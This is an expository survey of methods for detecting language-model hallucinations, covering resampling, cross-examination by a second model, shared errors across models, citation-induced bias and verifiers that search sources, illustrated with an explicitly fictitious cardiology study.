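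Yona and colleagues see the same trade-off in the published results for SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most leading models answer nearly everything and make many errors. The few that make fewer errors refuse more questions and give fewer right answers, and no model combines high accuracy with few errors. Extra reasoning before the answer does not seem to help, since several studies Yona and colleagues cite found that it increased hallucinations or made models less willing to abstain.

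This argument rests on existing detectors, and Yona and colleagues present the limit as a conjecture. In the table for Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy reaches 0.92 on varying errors, close to the 0.95 at which the loss becomes small, so the overlap comes largely from repeated errors.

Yona and colleagues propose matching a model's wording to its uncertainty, which gives resampling another use. If "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, a user can test the claim by asking again. A professor persona that writes that Harlan and Voss "clearly showed" a fall of 11%, but names them in only four of ten samples, is overstating how settled the answer is. Researchers could run the same comparison with a neutral prompt to see whether the persona makes the wording firmer without making the answers more stable. But if the persona names Harlan and Voss in all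 ten samples, the confident wording passes the test even though the citation is wrong. Yona and colleagues would call that error an "honest mistake", which only more stored knowledge can correct.

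## Cross-examination by a second model

A second model can ask about other details of the study and look for answers that contradict each other. This can expose Harlan and Voss as invented even if the professor of cardiology names them in all ten answers to the same question. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, took this method from the courtroom, where a lawyer tries to lead a witness into a contradiction. They call the model that made the claim the examinee and the model that asks the questions the examiner.

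### From the opening questions to the verdict

An examination has three stages:

1. *Setup.* The examiner receives a claim, such as "The Greek god of marriage is Hera", and writes questions that would help to check it. A program puts them to the examinee one at a time.
2. *Follow-up.* The examiner reads the answers and says whether it has more questions. If it does, it writes them and the examinee answers. This continues until the examiner has no more questions or reaches a limit of five turns.
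3. *Verdict.* The examiner says whether the claim is correct or incorrect. If it gives no clear verdict, the program counts the claim as rejected.

In the Hera example, the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage was, who Zeus's wife was and whether Hera had any connection with marriage. The examinee answered "Hymenaeus" to the first question, contradicting its own claim, and the examiner rejected the claim after one follow-up question. The examinee had stored the right answer but gave a wrong one in its original claim.

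### Precision and recall

Cohen and colleagues used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, LAMA and PopQA. LAMA consists of facts to complete, such as where Bailey Peninsula is located, and PopQA includes many questions about little-known subjects. The researchers turned each answer into a claim, compared it automatically with the reference answer, and checked by hand every claim marked wrong.

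The table shows precision, the share of rejected claims that were false, and recall, the share of false claims that the examiner rejected. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) was both examiner and examinee, and a majority of three examinations decided the verdict. One of the two simpler methods asks the model whether it is sure of its claim. The other repeats the original question and lets the model answer "I don't know".

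| Question set | True claims | "Are you sure?" (precision / recall) | "I don't know" allowed | Cross-examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 80.9% | 82.3 / 25.2 | 49.1 / 52.4 | 86.6 / 75.8 |
| TriviaQA | 77.2% | 79.9 / 17.9 | 48.7 / 66.5 | 84.5 / 80.8 |
| Natural Questions | 53.3% | 85.2 / 29.1 | 62.5 / 60.7 | 82.3 / 76.1 |
| PopQA | 45.6% | 78.4 / 35.7 | 70.0 / 61.1 | 87.0 / 84.0 |

On LAMA, about 191 of 1,000 claims were false. The examiner caught about 145 of these and also rejected about 22 true claims. Between 5% and 6% of the claims it accepted were false, compared with 19% of all the claims.

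GPT-3 examining its own claims did slightly worse, with precision of 79% to 83% and recall of 71% to 78%. When ChatGPT examined claims by the much weaker LLaMA-7B, precision reached 88% on PopQA. But three-quarters of LLaMA's PopQA claims were false, so rejecting every claim would have given a precision of 75%.

Asking a model "Are you sure?" is a weak baseline for judging cross-examination because it calls for a one-word answer. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo judged its own sentences in a single turn. It caught 21.9% of its hallucinations when it answered directly and 58.2% when it reasoned step by step first. Some of cross-examination's advantage may therefore come from the extra text the model writes before the verdict.

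The value of the follow-up stage is also uncertain. Cohen and colleagues report that removing it lowered GPT-3's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 78.0 to 68.3 on Natural Questions. But the 78.0 came from a majority of three examinations, and a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5. If the version without follow-ups also used a single examination, nearly all of the drop comes from running one examination instead of three.

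### The professor under questioning

Suppose the professor has just cited Harlan and Voss. The examiner asks how many people took part in the study, and the professor says the trial enrolled 212 adults over seventy. The examiner asks where Harlan and Voss worked, and the professor says both were at the Northgate Heart Institute. Asked about related papers, the professor says Voss published the first-year results in 2012, while she and Harlan were at Calder University. The examiner then asks how the trial divided its participants, and the professor says 170 people walked every day and 170 did not.

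The trial now has either 212 participants or 340, and the authors have two employers. The examiner concludes that the claim is incorrect. (All these details are as fictitious as the study.)

Cross-examination relies on true statements being consistent with one another. A network that has stored a well-known trial has probably also stored who ran it, where, and what the same team did next, and those facts agree because they describe the same events. An invented trial has no such related facts, so each answer only has to sound plausible.

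Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each new answer has a 80% chance of fitting the earlier ones if the study is invented and a 98% chance if the model has stored a real study. If the answers are independent, the invented story is still consistent after six questions 26% of the time (0.8⁶) and the true one 89% of the time (0.98⁶). In the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, the prompts included the earlier rounds, which makes it easier for an examinee to keep a false story consistent. A stricter examiner could put each question in a new conversation, as Agrawal and colleagues did when they asked for a paper's authors three times.

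A real but obscure trial can fail cross-examination in the same way, because the model may have stored its title but not its sample size. Looking up the reference would show whether the trial exists.

Asking a model for evidence can also lead it to invent more details. The examiners asked for evidence in about 30% of the examinations that Cohen and colleagues read closely. In one, GPT-3 had correctly claimed that Cristiano Ronaldo joined Manchester United in 2003. When asked which club he joined that year, it named Sporting CP, the club he was leaving. When the examiner asked for proof, it cited official documents confirming the transfer. A model playing a professor may also invent related papers when asked to name them, although each one gives the user another reference to look up.

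### One model in both roles

Cohen and colleagues often used the same model as examiner and examinee because the two then share the same knowledge. The method works in that setting, so the examiner doesn't need to know more than the examinee. The model may have enough knowledge to contradict its own claim, but a single question does not reveal this.

They also tested claims that the models had made up on request, such as a statement that Fontenay is in Antarctica. By majority vote, ChatGPT rejected 87% to 99% of its own made-up claims, depending on the question set, and GPT-3 rejected 76% to 99%. Many of these claims were probably easier to reject than ordinary errors, because the model had been told to give a wrong answer and may well have been able to give the right one.

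A model in both roles can also accept a contradiction. ChatGPT claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, when it has six. Under questioning, it said that the shape has eight faces and twelve edges, which is right, and repeated that it has eight vertices. These numbers cannot all be true. For any solid of this kind, Euler's formula requires

vertices − edges + faces = 2

and here the result is 8 − 12 + 8 = 4. The examiner, also ChatGPT, concluded that the claim was correct.

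Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations by hand. The examinee had given at least one false answer in about 80% of those in which the examiner accepted a false claim. They suggest that in such cases the network has stored false facts that agree with each other. The octahedron example shows that the answers can also conflict without the examiner noticing. A different examiner might help with both problems if it does not make the same mistakes.

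### Errors that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In the first collection, which covers 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. In the second, which covers 349 models and usually has ten options per question, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

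Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. Even after the researchers allowed for these factors, pairs of more accurate models shared more errors. Choosing two strong models from different companies therefore does not guarantee independent judgments.

How an examiner misjudges another model depends on which of the two is stronger. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, with its answers as the answer key for the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because mistakes they shared with the judge counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their right answers counted as wrong whenever the judge was mistaken.

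Newer models show the same pattern in a much smaller test. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. The chance figures account for each model's tendency to favour certain answer letters.

| Claude model | Questions both models got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
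| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The difference for Opus 4.7 was not statistically significant, and Ding calls the comparison exploratory. All four models got six of the questions wrong, though the answer key may be wrong for some of these.

Adding more models does not remove shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote did not always select that answer.

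These percentages look much worse than the 9.6% of repeated errors that Llama-3.1-70B shared with Qwen2.5-14B, partly because the studies divide by different totals. Suppose model A gets 30 of 100 questions wrong and model B gets 20 wrong. Both are wrong on 12, and on 9 of those they give the same answer. Kim and colleagues would divide 9 by 12 and report 75%. Dividing by all 30 of A's errors, which is closer to how the 9.6% was measured, gives 30%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides by the number of cases where at least one model is wrong, which gives 9/38, or 24%.

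The share of A's errors that the examiner would also make is the most useful figure for someone choosing an examiner. Multiple-choice questions also inflate the overlap because they offer only a few wrong answers. An open question about a cardiology study allows thousands, so a second model is very unlikely to have stored the same Harlan and Voss reference. It may still accept the reference because it looks normal.

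### When the claim comes with a citation

An examiner that knows nothing about a study may be swayed by how the professor presents it. Researchers have tested one part of an authoritative style, the citation.

In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) tested 110,282 claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine, half of them true. They presented each claim once with a real citation and once with an invented one, for 220,564 prompts, and compared the results with those for the claim alone. Each citation gave an author, a journal or other source, and a year, in one of 40 layouts, such as "According to" followed by the source. The researchers told another model, Qwen3-8B, whether each claim was true and had it label each reply as hallucinated or not. They interpret a hallucinated reply to a true claim as denying a correct fact.

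Real and invented citations both increased hallucination in all seven models tested, averaged over true and false claims. The table shows the increase from an invented citation, in percentage points, compared with the same claims without a citation.

| Model | Hallucination rate on true claims | Rise on true claims | Effect on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | 22.3 | Fewer hallucinations |
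| GPT 5.4 mini | 37.3% | 19.6 | Fewer hallucinations |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 15.0 | Fewer hallucinations |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | 10.2 | More hallucinations |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | 3.8 | More hallucinations |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | 3.7 | More hallucinations |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | 3.2 | No clear change |

Llama, GPT and Claude are the exceptions. A citation seemed to make them examine false claims more closely, and their hallucination rates on those claims fell by between 6.5 points (Claude) and 13.9 points (Llama). But their hallucination rates on true claims rose more than any other model's. The simplest explanation is that a citation made them more inclined to disbelieve any claim, without making them better at telling true from false. An examiner like this would reject Harlan and Voss more often, but it would also reject real studies more often.

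Khurana and colleagues describe true claims with invented citations as the worst condition for every model, but their figures contradict this for two of the models. Gemma 3 4B hallucinated on 42.2% of false claims that had no citation, and DeepSeek V3.2 on 19.4%. Both rates are higher than the same models' rates in the table.

Some of the apparent denials may be reasonable objections to the citation. Half of the citations came from a different field than the claim, so even a real publication was often irrelevant to the claim. A reply that a law journal did not establish a fact about chemistry may be right about the journal and still be labeled a hallucination.

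The journal's reputation made almost no difference. Rates varied by at most 3.7 points across four levels of prestige, with no consistent trend. The citation format mattered more, with gaps of 4 to 17 points between formats. Citations that opened the sentence were among the most harmful in most models, and a bare author and year did the least harm in six of the seven models.

A smaller study found larger effects on false claims. Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*, paired 82,000 false claims with invented citations, either at random or by similarity of topic. GPT-4o-mini's hallucination rate rose from 24.0% without a citation to 63.6% with a random one and 61.0% with one on a similar topic. In the same order, the rates were 34.6%, 53.3% and 45.8% for Mistral-7B, and 62.5%, 77.9% and 70.8% for Falcon-7B.

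GPT-4.1 labelled the replies in this study, and it was right on only 75.2% of a separate test set. It could not look up sources, and it had the same weakness that the study was measuring. In one case it passed a reply that credited *The Wall Street Journal* with an article the newspaper never published.

Neither study had one model cross-examine another or tested a confident tone without a citation. Still, they suggest that an examiner should judge the finding separately from its source. The program could first remove the names and journal and ask the examiner whether walking lowers blood pressure by 11% in people over seventy, then look up the reference.

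### Should the professor stay in character?

Cohen and colleagues gave their examinees no persona. No study in this section compares examinees that keep a persona during questioning with examinees that drop it, though there are arguments for both approaches.

If the examinee keeps the professor prompt, it behaves as it would with a real user, and the examination tests whether the professor's story is consistent. But a professor is expected to know the details of a study, so the persona may give a sample size where the default assistant would say that it cannot confirm the study exists. The persona's willingness to retract may also depend on how developers created it, since Sturgeon and colleagues' historical characters defended their false claims far more often when they had been trained more thoroughly.

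Removing the persona tests what the network outputs without it. The result for deliberate falsehoods offers this approach some indirect support, because an instruction also produced those claims and the examiner rejected most of them. However, Cohen and colleagues did not compare examinations with and without that instruction.

A user could run both examinations and compare the answers, as with resampling under the two prompts. The questions to the neutral assistant should not assume the study exists. For example, the user could ask "Which trials have tested daily walking in people over seventy?" instead of "How many people took part in Harlan and Voss's trial?", which encourages the assistant to make up a number.

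The examiner should also read the whole conversation, not just the last answer. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) reports that models tend to waver when a conversation starts from a hallucinated answer. In one example, a model answered *The Book of Mormon* to a question about a different satirical musical. Later it briefly named the right work, then went back to its error and defended it.

### Examiners that can search, and the cost

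Later systems have made the questioning more systematic. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) breaks a model's explanation into simple subject-relation-object statements and generates follow-up questions from them.

Other methods check answers against sources. In *HalluHard* (2026), a second model plays the user and asks follow-up questions about legal cases, research or medical guidelines, and every answer must include citations. A separate judging system then checks whether each reference is correct and whether it supports the claim. The check on support can catch errors that the lookup test misses, such as a professor citing a real paper for a result it does not contain.

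*DEER* (2025) verifies long reports sentence by sentence and retrieves outside documents where necessary. Many sentences depend on a citation given earlier in the report. Unless the verifier traces these sentences back to their citations, it can directly check at most 62.5% of the verifiable content.

An examiner with documents can still rely on its memory or treat agreement as proof. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses prompts that forbid both. One model looks for the strongest case that the evidence supports, and another looks for counterevidence without seeing the first model's reply. The prompts also tell both models not to invent an opposing position, because an invented one could lead to true claims being rejected.

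When a claim has a reference, searching for that reference makes much of the questioning unnecessary. If no index or journal contains Harlan and Voss's study, the second model doesn't need to ask for its sample size. Cross-examination remains useful for claims without a reference and for users without access to a database.

Cross-examination also takes more computation than simple resampling. ChatGPT asked an average of seven questions per claim. One examination takes about 14 model calls, including the answers, the examiner's opening, its follow-up decisions and the verdict, and a majority vote over three examinations takes about 40. Resampling takes five to ten answers plus the comparisons between them. The later calls in an examination are also longer, because each includes the conversation so far.

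Having the second model answer the original question and comparing the two models' answers takes less computation than cross-examination. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) showed in *Verify when Uncertain* that resampling alone has little room to improve. They trained a small neural network to make the best possible use of the agreement among ten samples, and existing methods already performed nearly as well. Adding ten answers from Llama-3-70B raised the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10, averaged over the models they tested.

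The extra computation is about

p × (size of the second model ÷ size of the first)

where p is the share of questions sent to the second model. With a 70-billion-parameter verifier for a 7-billion-parameter model, checking every question adds ten times the computation of resampling. Xue and colleagues reduce this by calling the verifier only when the agreement among the samples is neither high nor low. To keep 95% of the improvement, they still had to send it 72% to 87% of the questions, depending on the question set. With 40% to 49%, they kept 70% of it.

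The program accepts an answer without calling the verifier if the samples agree closely enough, so it can miss an invented detail that appears in every sample, such as a professor naming Harlan and Voss all ten times. Verifying these answers too would catch some of the inventions, but it would lose much of the saving from skipping the verifier.
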